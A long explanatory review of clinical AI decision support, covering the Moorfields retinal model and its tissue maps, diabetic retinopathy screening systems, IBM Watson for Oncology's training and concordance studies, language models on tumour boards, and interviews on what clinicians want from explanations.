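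The optometrists agreed with the hospital's diagnosis in 81% of cases without the model, 75% when they saw the model's diagnosis and 68% when they also saw the map. But they reported trusting the model more when they could see the map.

The drop from 75% to 68% came from cases in which the model was right. In those cases, showing the optometrists the map as well as the diagnosis reduced their correct answers from 199 to 174 out of 210. Where the model was wrong, adding the map raised the number of correct answers only from 25 to 30 out of 90, which could be chance.

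Two cases suggest why. In the first, the eye was healthy, but the map marked small traces of a thin membrane on the surface of the retina. The model correctly classified the eye as normal, but seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. In the second, the patient had the "dry" form of macular degeneration, which is not urgent. The map marked some possible fluid, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form. On closely matched cases without a map, 29 of the 30 had given the right answer.

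The people who labelled the training slices were told to mark every trace of a feature, however harmless. The second network learned from clinical diagnoses that many of these traces don't matter, but the optometrists who saw them hadn't learned this. A sentence in the optometrists' training material about what the colours mean might have prevented some mistakes.

The study shows little about how the model would affect ordinary work, since the model is usually wrong much less often than it was in these cases. The optometrists had only basic training with the map, and Carmichael and colleagues point out that some of the "wrong" answers were defensible, because a specialist might also have diagnosed a membrane. Still, the result counts against the idea that a faithful explanation must help, since people drew the wrong conclusions from a map that accurately showed the second network's input.

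### Why the model did not reach routine care

In 2018 Moorfields expected clinical trials and then regulatory approval. If these went well, the hospital could use the finished product for free at all its sites for an initial five years. DeepMind's health team moved to Google Health, and Moorfields transferred its agreements there in September 2019.

The next trial, HERMES, was a much harder test of the model. Between July 2021 and March 2023, high-street optometrists in the UK recruited patients they suspected of having retinal disease. *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model could process scans from only 204 of 396 participants. The trial had already excluded people without a good-quality scan, so blurred images were not the main reason. The model supported two of the makes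 of scanner the practices owned, and even among scans from those makes, 30% had an unsuitable size or file format, according to the full report to the trial's public funder, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025).

The model's sensitivity for patients who needed any hospital referral was 96%, but its specificity was only 20%. These figures imply that 35 of the 204 patients did not need to go to hospital and that the model would have referred 28 of them anyway. For urgent referrals, its sensitivity was 74% and its specificity 90%. The hospital specialists who reviewed scans in the trial achieved 96% and 99% on their own group of patients, though they could also read the clinical history.

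The specificity was much lower than in the 2018 results, but the networks may not be the main cause. Sharma and colleagues also compared the model's advice with its own fixed referral rules instead of with clinicians' judgment. By those rules, every patient whom the model referred did need a referral. The rules refer anyone with a listed disease to the hospital, whereas a specialist who knows the patient's history and wishes may leave a mild case with the optometrist. The team did this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence, but the explanation is plausible. A clinician would quickly find this problem in a table of which diagnoses lead to which referrals, but not in the tissue map.

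HERMES also showed that remote review by hospital clinicians was a good alternative to the model. In half of the practices, optometrists sent their scans to these clinicians, who replied within 48 hours. One of the 27 urgent referrals in this group was unnecessary, compared with 24 of 38 in the group using the ordinary system. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model would have to compare it with this service as well as with optometrists working alone.

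In *The human driving AI in ophthalmology* (Jones, 2025), Pearse Keane, the Moorfields ophthalmologist who started the project, described other obstacles. The 2018 model was experimental code, and engineers would have to rewrite it with every line documented before it could become a medical device. Regulators want clinical evidence from different regions, and evidence for every OCT machine if a company claims that its software runs on all of them. A hospital can't easily provide customer support in another city or defend a lawsuit from another country, so it needs a commercial partner, and nobody has settled who would pay. In February 2025 Keane said the model was "still not in routine use", and he did not list a lack of explanations among the obstacles.

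### RETFound

Keane's research group has since developed a different kind of model, RETFound, which it published in *Nature* in 2023. RETFound is a foundation model, meaning a general network that other teams adapt to their own tasks. It was trained on 1.6 million retinal images without needing doctors to label them. The training program hid patches of each image and adjusted the network until it could fill them in, which requires the network to learn a good deal about how retinas normally look. A team with a modest number of labelled scans can then train it further to detect a particular disease.

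Keane's group made RETFound freely available, and he told Jones that people were already adapting it for use in China and Brazil. The group also uses it to look in the eye for signs of disease elsewhere in the body. Keane expects, but has not shown, that new abilities will appear if the training set grows to 10 million images.

RETFound could help with the shortage of labelled scans, which is a serious problem for rare diseases, but it doesn't help a clinician check a referral. Its internal features have no names such as "fluid" or "membrane", so a team that wanted a tissue map like the Moorfields model's would have to build it separately. Hospitals that adapt RETFound would also face the regulatory and commercial work that delayed the earlier model.

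### IDx-DR and a narrower question

Keane told Jones that most of the AI systems available to eye clinics screen photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the retina's small vessels. The damage often occurs long before the patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular checks even if they see well. Most of those checks find nothing that needs treatment.

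In 2018, IDx-DR, made by a company in Iowa, became the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to make this decision without a specialist. Staff in a family doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the software checks whether the photographs are good enough. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it advises another test in a year. This goes beyond the decision support that Moorfields intended, because no clinician has to read the photographs before the patient gets the result.

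Abràmoff and colleagues reported the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites in the United States. The staff who took the photographs had no previous experience and received brief training. An independent reading centre graded more detailed photographs and OCT scans of the same eyes to establish who had the disease.

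IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% the team had set in advance. It gave a result for 96% of the participants. If 100 of 1,000 people screened had more than mild disease, the software would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people who didn't need it, so about half of the referrals would be correct. That may be acceptable in screening, where an unnecessary referral means an extra appointment and a missed patient should return in a year. The same accuracy would be poor for wet macular degeneration, which needs treatment sooner than that.

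IDx-DR resembles the Moorfields model in that separate detectors look for recognisable signs, such as small haemorrhages, and another algorithm combines their results. But showing these signs to a family doctor's assistant would achieve little if she can't read a retinal photograph. She needs to know how often the result is right and what to do when the software rejects an image.

The trial also tested the camera, staff and software together in the kind of office that would use them, whereas the 2018 Moorfields study tested a model on stored scans. IDx-DR's task was much easier, with one disease, one yes-or-no question and one type of camera, and its developers could collect evidence for exactly that use.

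### Google's system in Thai clinics

Software that does well in a trial may still fail in another clinic. Google developed a neural network that graded diabetic retinopathy in stored photographs about as well as specialists did, then took it to Thailand, where eye specialists are scarce. Nurses in local clinics already photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for grading, which often took weeks. The software could grade them within minutes.

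*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020) reports what Beede and colleagues found when they watched the nurses work and interviewed them at 11 clinics. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses gave it in the first six months. Google had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong grades, but many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim. Some rejected images looked readable to the nurses.

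Under the study's rules, a patient whose image failed had to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the trip to be unnecessary. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, since each photograph had to be sent to a distant computer.

The nurses needed a darker room, a faster connection and a sensible rule for rejected images. An explanation of why the network gave a particular grade would not have solved these problems. In its report on the study, the technology news site Fudzilla (2020) noted that approval standards in the United States and Europe focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes for patients.

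A larger study of the same system had better results. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022). They compared the software, and the retina specialists who checked its results as a safeguard, with an expert standard. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, while the specialists had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 95.5%. This is good evidence that the network remained accurate when it moved from stored photographs to working clinics. It doesn't show that fewer patients lost their sight, which would take years to find out and would depend on whether those referred got treatment.

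### Where diabetic screening stands

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, competes with EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, and AEYE-DS, which it cleared in 2022. Both competitors are cleared to detect diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the images. Developers are also taking the method to places with few eye doctors. According to Jones, a programme in the remote Pilbara region of Western Australia won AU$5 million in October 2024 to deploy a mobile retinal camera with built-in AI, mainly for Indigenous communities.

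Keane warns that a model may work less well for people unlike those in its training data, and he doesn't yet know whether one global model or several local ones would be better. The Pilbara programme will have to check how well the model works on its own patients. It will also have to count rejected photographs and find out how many of the people it refers reach a specialist, because a correct referral is of little use to a patient who can't travel hundreds of kilometres to the nearest eye clinic.

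## Recommending cancer treatment: Watson for Oncology and its successors

Doctors who used Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold from about 2015, had to judge its advice largely by the reasons shown on the screen, because a poor choice of cancer treatment may never be discovered. An unnecessary hospital referral by the Moorfields model, by contrast, is discovered when a specialist sees the patient. The reasons Watson showed were journal articles, which the software looked up separately from the advice.

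### What went in and what came out

Watson became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM advertised the cancer version as a machine that processed medical records and research papers, but hospitals found it less automatic. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which republished a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, describes a nurse in Florida who spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details before clicking a button marked "Ask Watson". Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

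The breast cancer module had a list of 270 facts that might affect treatment, including the features of the tumour, the patient's other illnesses, earlier treatments and how well her organs worked (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*). Somebody had to find these facts in the medical notes. In *Journal Review*, a critique of the best-known study of Watson, Coiera (2018) suggests that the doctors who entered the cases may have done the hardest part of the job. That study didn't check whether two doctors would have entered the same case in the same way.

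Watson labeled each possible treatment "recommended" (shown in green), "for consideration" (orange or yellow) or "not recommended" (red). The doctor could then open articles that supported an option.

### How Memorial Sloan Kettering trained it

In 2012 IBM agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, that the hospital's doctors would train Watson. A STAT reporter sat in on a session where three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers had to decide what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation specialist pointed out that there wasn't a randomised trial for every decision, and that without evidence it was hard to know whether a treatment belonged in green, the recommended category. The doctors still assigned each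 option a colour, because the system required one.

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes internal IBM slides about the system's training. One or two doctors trained it for each type of cancer, using patients they had invented. By July 2017 there were 635 training cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. Even ten yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 1,024 combinations, so the training cases can have covered only a small share of the possible combinations, although many of these lead to the same treatment.

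The hospital replied that it had started with real records in 2014, but IBM found invented cases more suitable. Old records contain treatments that doctors have since abandoned and leave out options the hospital rarely used. This is a sensible reason, but invented patients have no outcomes, so Watson could learn from them only which treatment a few specialists preferred, not which one kept people alive longest. STAT's reporters found that even when the trainers added real cases, Watson did not learn from how those patients fared.

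Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, told STAT that this was "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that experience with a vast number of patients is the next best thing to randomised trials. That may be right, and a patient in a small town might be glad to have his opinion. But many users didn't know whose opinion they were getting. A doctor in Florida told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation".

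### Where the supporting articles came from

Watson chose treatments and found evidence for them in separate steps. The training cases determined which treatments went into which group. Watson then searched a library of journals and guidelines for material that matched the patient and the treatment. Scientific American reports that the recommendations came from how doctors trained Watson, not from this outside literature. Suwanvecho and colleagues, whose study IBM funded and partly staffed, describe the same arrangement, with training cases as the "source of ground truth" and a searchable body of literature. Critics and IBM's own researchers agree on this, so it is fairly secure.

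Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when it had spread there. The supporting study showed that taxanes worked in patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Nothing on the screen explained why Watson had recommended one for a patient whose cancer had not.

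The articles had low faithfulness as explanations of the software, but they still had some use. A good trial is a reason to give a drug regardless of why Watson listed it, and Kang could see that this trial involved a different kind of patient, so he had reason to doubt the advice. The risk of trusting Watson too much is greater when the article does fit the patient. An oncologist in Florida said the articles made him more confident in a chemotherapy his team had already chosen. They could reasonably have that effect, but they weren't evidence of how well Watson chose between drugs.

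### How often Watson agreed with doctors

Most research on Watson measured its concordance with a hospital's tumour board, the team that meets to choose treatments.

The best-known result comes from Bangalore. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) reported that Watson's recommendations matched a tumor board's decisions in 93% of 638 breast cancers. They counted a match if the board's treatment was in either of Watson's top two groups. Because new treatments had appeared since its first decisions, the board had also reviewed cases again in 2016, but only those where it had disagreed with Watson. As Coiera points out, this could only raise the figure, since nobody checked whether the board would now change its mind about cases where the two had agreed. Before the second review, the figure was 73%, or 46% counting only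 the treatments Watson marked green.

Results from elsewhere vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports a study of 250 patients in Shanghai, and *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects figures from several countries.

| Country | Cancer | Cases | Concordance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
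| India | Breast | 638 | 93% (73% before second review) | Somashekhar and colleagues |
| China | Colon and rectal | 250 | 91% | *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* |
| Thailand | Nine types | 590 | about 80% | *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* |
| Denmark | Not specified | Not published | about 33% | Scientific American |

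*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from South Korea, China and India. It put overall concordance between Watson and the tumor boards at 81.5%, though its figures for early and late cancers add up to 84%. Only 53% of the boards' choices were in Watson's green (recommended) group. Agreement was highest for breast cancer, at 89%, and lowest for stomach cancer, at 58%. In the seven studies with full details, Watson had marked the board's treatment red (not recommended) in almost one case in ten.

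### Why agreement is not accuracy

A hospital that chooses between programs by their concordance with a tumour board could buy the worse one. Suppose the best treatment for each of 100 patients is known, and the board chose it for 80 of them. Program A agrees with the board on 90 patients, including all 20 the board got wrong, and picks a worse treatment for the other 10. Its concordance is 90%, but it is right for only 70 patients. Program B picks the best treatment for all 100 patients, but its concordance is only 80% because it disagrees with the board on the 20 the board got wrong.

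If program A were used in a country where the public insurer won't pay for a drug the program recommends in 30 of those 90 cases, doctors there would prescribe something else in those 30. Concordance would fall to 60% without any change in the software.

Much of the variation between countries in how often doctors agreed with Watson probably comes from local differences in insurance, cost and treatment guidelines. Researchers in South Korea found that national insurance didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. In one Chinese comparison, cost was the main reason for disagreement. Oncologists at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok follow Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, and the Danish doctors thought Watson relied too much on American studies. Agreement in Bangalore was lower for most older patients, and Coiera suggests the board may have been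 avoiding aggressive treatment in people with other illnesses.

IBM allowed hospitals to add local treatments, but Nan Chen, who ran the programme at Bumrungrad, said his doctors saw little point in adding their own practice to Watson and then getting it back as recommendations. He thought the adapted version was far more useful at a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists, where doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Those patients may well have received better care than before, but the hospital had nobody who could recognise a bad recommendation.

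Suwanvecho and colleagues used a better method at Bumrungrad. They paired Watson's recommendation with the treatment the patient had received and asked a panel of the hospital's oncologists to judge both without knowing which was which. The panel found Watson's treatment unacceptable in 75 of 313 pairs and the doctors' in 47. It rejected both in 28 pairs, so Watson and the treating doctors could both be wrong about the same patient.

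Even so, the test favoured Watson in some ways. The researchers left out cases where its treatment wasn't available in Thailand, and the panel never reviewed the 166 pairs in which the two treatments were identical. The test also slightly disadvantaged Watson, because "acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practice. It could not show whether doctors do better with Watson than without it. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite one study closer to that question, in which a tumour board used Watson for difficult breast cancers. The board changed 5% of its decisions, and the share that followed guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. That is encouraging, but following guidelines more often does not necessarily mean that patients live longer.

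### The MD Anderson project and the internal slides

In 2012 MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on a system separate from Watson for Oncology, the Oncology Expert Advisor, initially for leukaemia. The hospital put the project on hold in late 2016. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that an audit found the hospital had spent $62.1 million on the project and skirted its university's purchasing rules.

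The audit was a review of "procurement procedures", according to its title as quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the system's advice. Lynda Chin, who had led the project, told STAT that her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to interpret the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in medical notes. She said the team also had too few patients to find out which treatments suited which groups, since even 10,000 people with lung cancer is a small number once you divide them up.

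Watson for Oncology continued, and by 2018 IBM said that 230 hospitals used it. But Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, had described problems with the product in presentations in June and July 2017, which STAT later obtained. According to his slides, its recommendations were "often inaccurate", some conflicted with national guidelines, and IBM's concordance studies were designed in a way that made negative findings unlikely. Norden warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" now that the product was on sale.

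In public, Norden had dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson, saying that nobody runs randomised trials of parachutes. The comparison is poor because the benefit of a parachute is obvious without a trial, whereas two reasonable cancer treatments may differ by a few months of average survival, which doctors need a trial to detect.

The most alarming slide concerned a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug whose label carries the strongest American safety warning because it can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the case was part of IBM's testing and that no real patient had received the advice. Testing is meant to find such mistakes, but this one still showed a fault in the software. In the later Thai study, the panel also rejected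 a combination that included bevacizumab for one patient, partly because of the risk of bleeding.

STAT wrote that the slides did not mention any harm to patients. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, overstated this by writing that no patients were harmed. There are no reports that Watson's advice injured a patient, but IBM had not published research on patient outcomes, and harm from a slightly worse drug would be hard to notice.

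IBM replied that it had improved the product with 11 software releases in a year and had added national guidelines for several cancers. Some of the complaints in the slides may not apply to those later versions. IBM eventually gave up the business. Citeline's *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses* reports that IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed them Merative. The article does not name Watson for Oncology among the products sold. AIplusInfo, a technology blog, dates the sale to January 2022 and estimates the price at $1 billion, after IBM had spent more than $4 billion assembling the division.

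### Whose values decide the order

Even a system with perfect evidence would have to decide what counts as a better treatment. Imagine that one drug gives patients with an advanced cancer 14 more months on average but makes them feel ill for most of that time, while another gives them 11 months with few side effects. If survival is all that matters, the first drug wins. Now suppose a patient values a month on the first drug at 60% of a healthy month, and a month on the second at 80%:

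first drug: 14 × 0.6 = 8.4

second drug: 11 × 0.8 = 8.8

The second drug now ranks higher, although the medical facts are the same. The order would be reversed for a patient who minded the side effects less.

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall focuses on this problem in *Computer knows best?* (2019), using Watson as her example. A system that ranks treatments has to put some goals ahead of others, such as a longer life ahead of a more comfortable one. If its designers fix those priorities and users can't see them, the patient may never learn that there was a choice to make. McDougall warns that this could bring back the paternalism of "doctor knows best" with a computer in the doctor's place. She wants "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals, and thinks these could help patients and doctors decide together.

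Ezio Di Nucci replied in the same journal that McDougall confuses AI in general with machine learning, overlooks how large collections of data could make treatment more personal, and fails to separate advice from decisions. The last objection is the strongest, because Watson only advised. An oncologist who knew that her patient dreaded nerve damage could choose an orange treatment over the green one, but she would have to realise that the colours reflected a preference about side effects as well as evidence. The point about data doesn't apply to Watson, which learned from doctors' preferences instead of patients' outcomes. It may apply better to later systems, though data on outcomes still don't measure how much a month of nausea matters to a patient.

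Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, took up this exchange and proposed measuring whether patients whose doctors use a system like Watson end up with treatments that match what they say matters to them. Researchers already measure this for decision aids, such as leaflets that set out a patient's options. This seems the best approach, because a ranked list might encourage one patient to ask questions and discourage another from mentioning what she wanted. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat with five doctors and a screen showing Watson's options, and took home a packet of possible treatments and articles. The doctor in charge told STAT that patients could use it to disagree with their doctors.

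### Language models on tumour boards

Someone had to enter each patient's details into Watson as a list of facts. A large language model, which is trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, can process doctors' notes as written and reply in ordinary prose. This removes much of the typing, and hospitals have been quick to try these models on tumour board cases. Most of the studies, though, again measure how often the software agrees with the board.

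*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* compared several models with 107 tumor board decisions about cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, and found agreement of about 60% to 70%. The board had chosen chemotherapy in 72% of the cases. If the researchers counted only the type of treatment, a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched or beaten the models. The paper acknowledges that this affects its results, and that a model that disagrees with a board isn't necessarily wrong.

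Another way to score a model is to compare its recommendations with written guidelines. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* did this for 30 patients who had had surgery, running ChatGPT three times on each case and taking the majority answer. ChatGPT fully matched the German guidelines in 21 cases and had major deviations from them in five. It was right by this standard for all ten stage I patients but only five of the ten stage II patients. This pattern is a concern because doctors need less help with the easy cases.

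Few studies have tested a model during real tumor board meetings. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a pilot with 17 patients and two models small enough to run on local computers. The board saw the models' recommendations only after making its own decision, so they could not influence it. The first treatment recommended matched the board's choice in only six cases for one model and seven for the other. One of the models also matched the board on whether to aim for a cure in only ten cases, while the other did so in 16.

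In one case the advice led to a substantial improvement, because it pointed out a follow-up examination that nobody had done. This was more useful than advice that merely matched the board's, and a doctor can verify in seconds that an examination is missing. But one patient in 17 is too few to tell how often this would happen, and the study's own margin of error runs from 0% to 29%.

Larger models may do better than those two, but they still fall well short of specialists. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tested 14 general and medical models on discussions from real tumour boards. When models answered an important question that a specialist had faced during the meeting, the best score for matching the specialist's answer was 3.43 out of 5. The best score for matching the board's conclusion was 2.78 out of 5, in a task where models simulated the whole discussion. *Can Language Models Identify Side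 Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's treatment advice was better than that of very junior trainees but worse than that of experienced oncologists.

Results also depend on which model a hospital picks. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, one widely used model's recommendations agreed substantially with the board's, while a second model's were more cautious and agreed less. Giving a model the current guidelines may help. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* found that Google's general model Gemini 2.5, when given guidelines, matched the board more often than MedGemma, a medical model that wasn't given them. Because the two differed in both model and information, the comparison can't show which made the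 difference.

### Checking a citation against the advice

A language model can give reasons and references for its advice in fluent English, but it can also invent a reference or cite a real paper for something the paper never found. Developers try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of guidelines and papers and gives the model the relevant passages, along with the patient's details, before it writes its answer. Unlike the articles attached to Watson's recommendations, these passages can influence the advice, although the model may still ignore or misread them.

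A doctor can check such a citation without knowing anything about the network. She can look up the paper, see whether it exists and supports the claim, and then judge whether its patients resembled hers. Comparing the patients matters most and takes the most expertise. Kang's taxane study was real and relevant to breast cancer, but the women in it had cancer that had spread further than his patient's.

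*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tries to automate some of this checking. Its system labels an existing treatment recommendation as supported, unsupported, in need of clinical review, or impossible to judge from the information given. The paper contrasts this with MEREDITH, an earlier system that used retrieval to suggest treatments itself, drawing on papers, trial registries, drug approvals and guidelines. MEREDITH's developers tested it on only ten fictional patients and focused on whether its suggestions were relevant. MTBBench, another test of cancer decisions, found that models still invented facts, struggled to reconcile conflicting evidence and lost track of the order of events.

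Separating the check from the advice is a good idea because a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know whether the evidence supports it for this patient, but often not what happened inside the model. Her ability to review the basis of the advice also matters in American regulation. But an automatic checker can make mistakes. If it wrongly labels a treatment as supported, a busy tumour board may not open the paper. If it flags too many sound recommendations, doctors will soon ignore it.

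## What clinicians say they need before relying on a system

Since about 2019, researchers have asked clinicians what they would want to know before acting on a model's output. Clinicians ask for the reasons behind a particular score, but many first want to know about the tool itself, such as which patients its developers tested it on, and others mainly want to know what to do next. Most of the people interviewed had never used the kind of tool they were asked about, so their answers are better evidence of what would make them willing to try one than of what would make it safe.

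### Two studies from 2019

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care doctors imagined software warning them that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency doctors imagined software ranking a patient who looked well as high risk.

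The doctors saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which facts about the patient had produced the score, so they could compare them with their own assessment. They would even accept a less accurate model if they knew why it fell short. In both imaginary cases the software contradicted the doctor, which is probably when a doctor most wants an explanation, so the interviews may overstate how often doctors would want one in ordinary work.

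*Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the network's strengths and weaknesses, its "subjective point-of-view" and what its designers had built it to do well. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to call borderline samples cancer can allow for this without asking for reasons each time. Knowing the same about a network would help her with every sample, whereas she would have to study a new heatmap for each one.

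### Questions about the tool

Later interviews showed the same interest in the tool's background. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, spoke to 11 Dutch clinicians from fields including surgery, radiology and general practice. Five brought up the training data, the sample size or how developers had validated the model without being asked about them. Unprompted answers like these are better evidence of interest than agreement with a survey statement. Röber and colleagues point to a similar finding in Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, which reports interviews with 12 health professionals and four students about how to introduce these tools to new users.

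Clinicians also want to know what a tool is for. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about software that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will get worse. One senior doctor would trust it to list which patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. This distinction is sensible because a wrong dose may do harm before anyone notices, whereas a doctor who visits the wrong patient first can discover the mistake at the bedside.

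Clinicians need to know how well a model performs on patients like the one in front of them, and this is the hardest information to supply. Suppose developers test a model on 1,000 people, ten of whom have a rare disease, and it detects nine of the ten. Its measured sensitivity for that disease is 90%, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A clinician who saw only the 90% would be far too confident in it.

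Röber and colleagues asked eight people about trust, and three said it comes automatically once a device has passed testing and certification. They already trust laboratory results without knowing how the equipment works. Relying on certification is reasonable if the hospital's patients and machines resemble those in the tests, but the Moorfields model got almost half its referrals wrong when its developers first tried it on another make of scanner.

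### Questions about the case

Clinicians who ask why a patient got a particular score usually want a short answer. Röber and colleagues showed ten interviewees three explanations of a prediction about an imaginary patient: a bar chart of how much each fact about the patient had raised or lowered the prediction, the smallest change in the facts that would have reversed it, and a set of simple rules that people could follow from start to finish. Most people preferred the bar chart because they could take it in at a glance. Some distrusted it for the same reason, and one asked, "is it really then that simple?" Two thought a long list of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot.

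The facts must also be useful to the clinician. Ten of the 14 Australian staff wanted information such as trends in breathing rate or blood pressure, not isolated routine figures. A senior nurse said a long stay was not a helpful reason for an alert, because everyone already knows that patients who stay longer are at greater risk of complications. The Toronto doctors had little use for examples of similar patients when time was short, partly because two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes.

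Six of the Australian staff also wanted the software to show how certain its predictions were. This helps only if the figures are accurate, so that about nine in ten of the predictions marked 90% certain are correct. Some of the Toronto doctors suggested showing alerts only for predictions with very high certainty, because staff who get too many alerts start to ignore them. That would reduce false alarms but also hide some true ones, perhaps most often for unusual patients, for whom a good model's predictions should be less certain.

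Clinicians may also have important information that the model lacks. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a mock-up to 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including four physicians. It displayed three imaginary patients and, for each, the risk that treatment would stop controlling the virus. Many staff looked first for the amount of virus in the blood and the count of CD4 immune cells, as they usually do at work. But they also judged risk by housing, money and family support, and complained that the tool left out much of this. A clinician who knows that her patient has just lost his home can allow for it only if she also knows that the score doesn't include housing. A list of factors missing from the model could be as useful to her as a chart of the factors it used.

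### Questions about what to do next

Some of the HIV clinicians thought they could already recognise a patient at risk. "I need something to intervene on," one said. Another wanted the explanation to show which problem to tackle. If half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, he would deal with that first.

This use of an explanation is understandable but risky, because a chart of what raised the score does not show what would help the patient. Suppose people whose treatment is failing feel ill and miss appointments. A model will learn that missed appointments predict failure. Text reminders might then improve attendance and lower the score without making the drugs work any better. Röber and colleagues warn that people often mistake such explanations for statements about causes. To know whether arranging transport would help, the clinic needs a study of patients who got transport.

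Clinicians also need results they can explain to patients. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 primary care and geriatrics staff in the English West Midlands. The GPs had to choose an antidepressant for Janet, an imaginary patient with several long-term illnesses, and then consider using software to help. One wanted to know how the risk of bleeding from taking sertraline with her aspirin compared to the risk to her heart from another drug that could raise her weight or blood pressure. Eleven of the 20 wanted results that patients could understand too, though a trainee worried that a full comparison might overwhelm them.

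A care coordinator at the HIV clinic liked a graph she could use to show patients what happens to their virus levels when they stop taking their medicine. Neither this graph nor showing a patient her options requires an explanation of the model.

### Where clinicians disagree

In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 UK clinicians who read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not particularly want to understand how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as it was highly accurate. An emergency doctor wanted "to know less, because we are overwhelmed with so many things." A few did want to understand the algorithm, either to know its weaknesses or to reassure patients that their doctors understood the machine.

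*Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support* (Leonard, Lyttle and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey answered by one senior clinician at each of 65 children's emergency departments in the UK and Ireland. Of these clinicians, 86% agreed that trust in machine learning tools for decision support depends on explainability.

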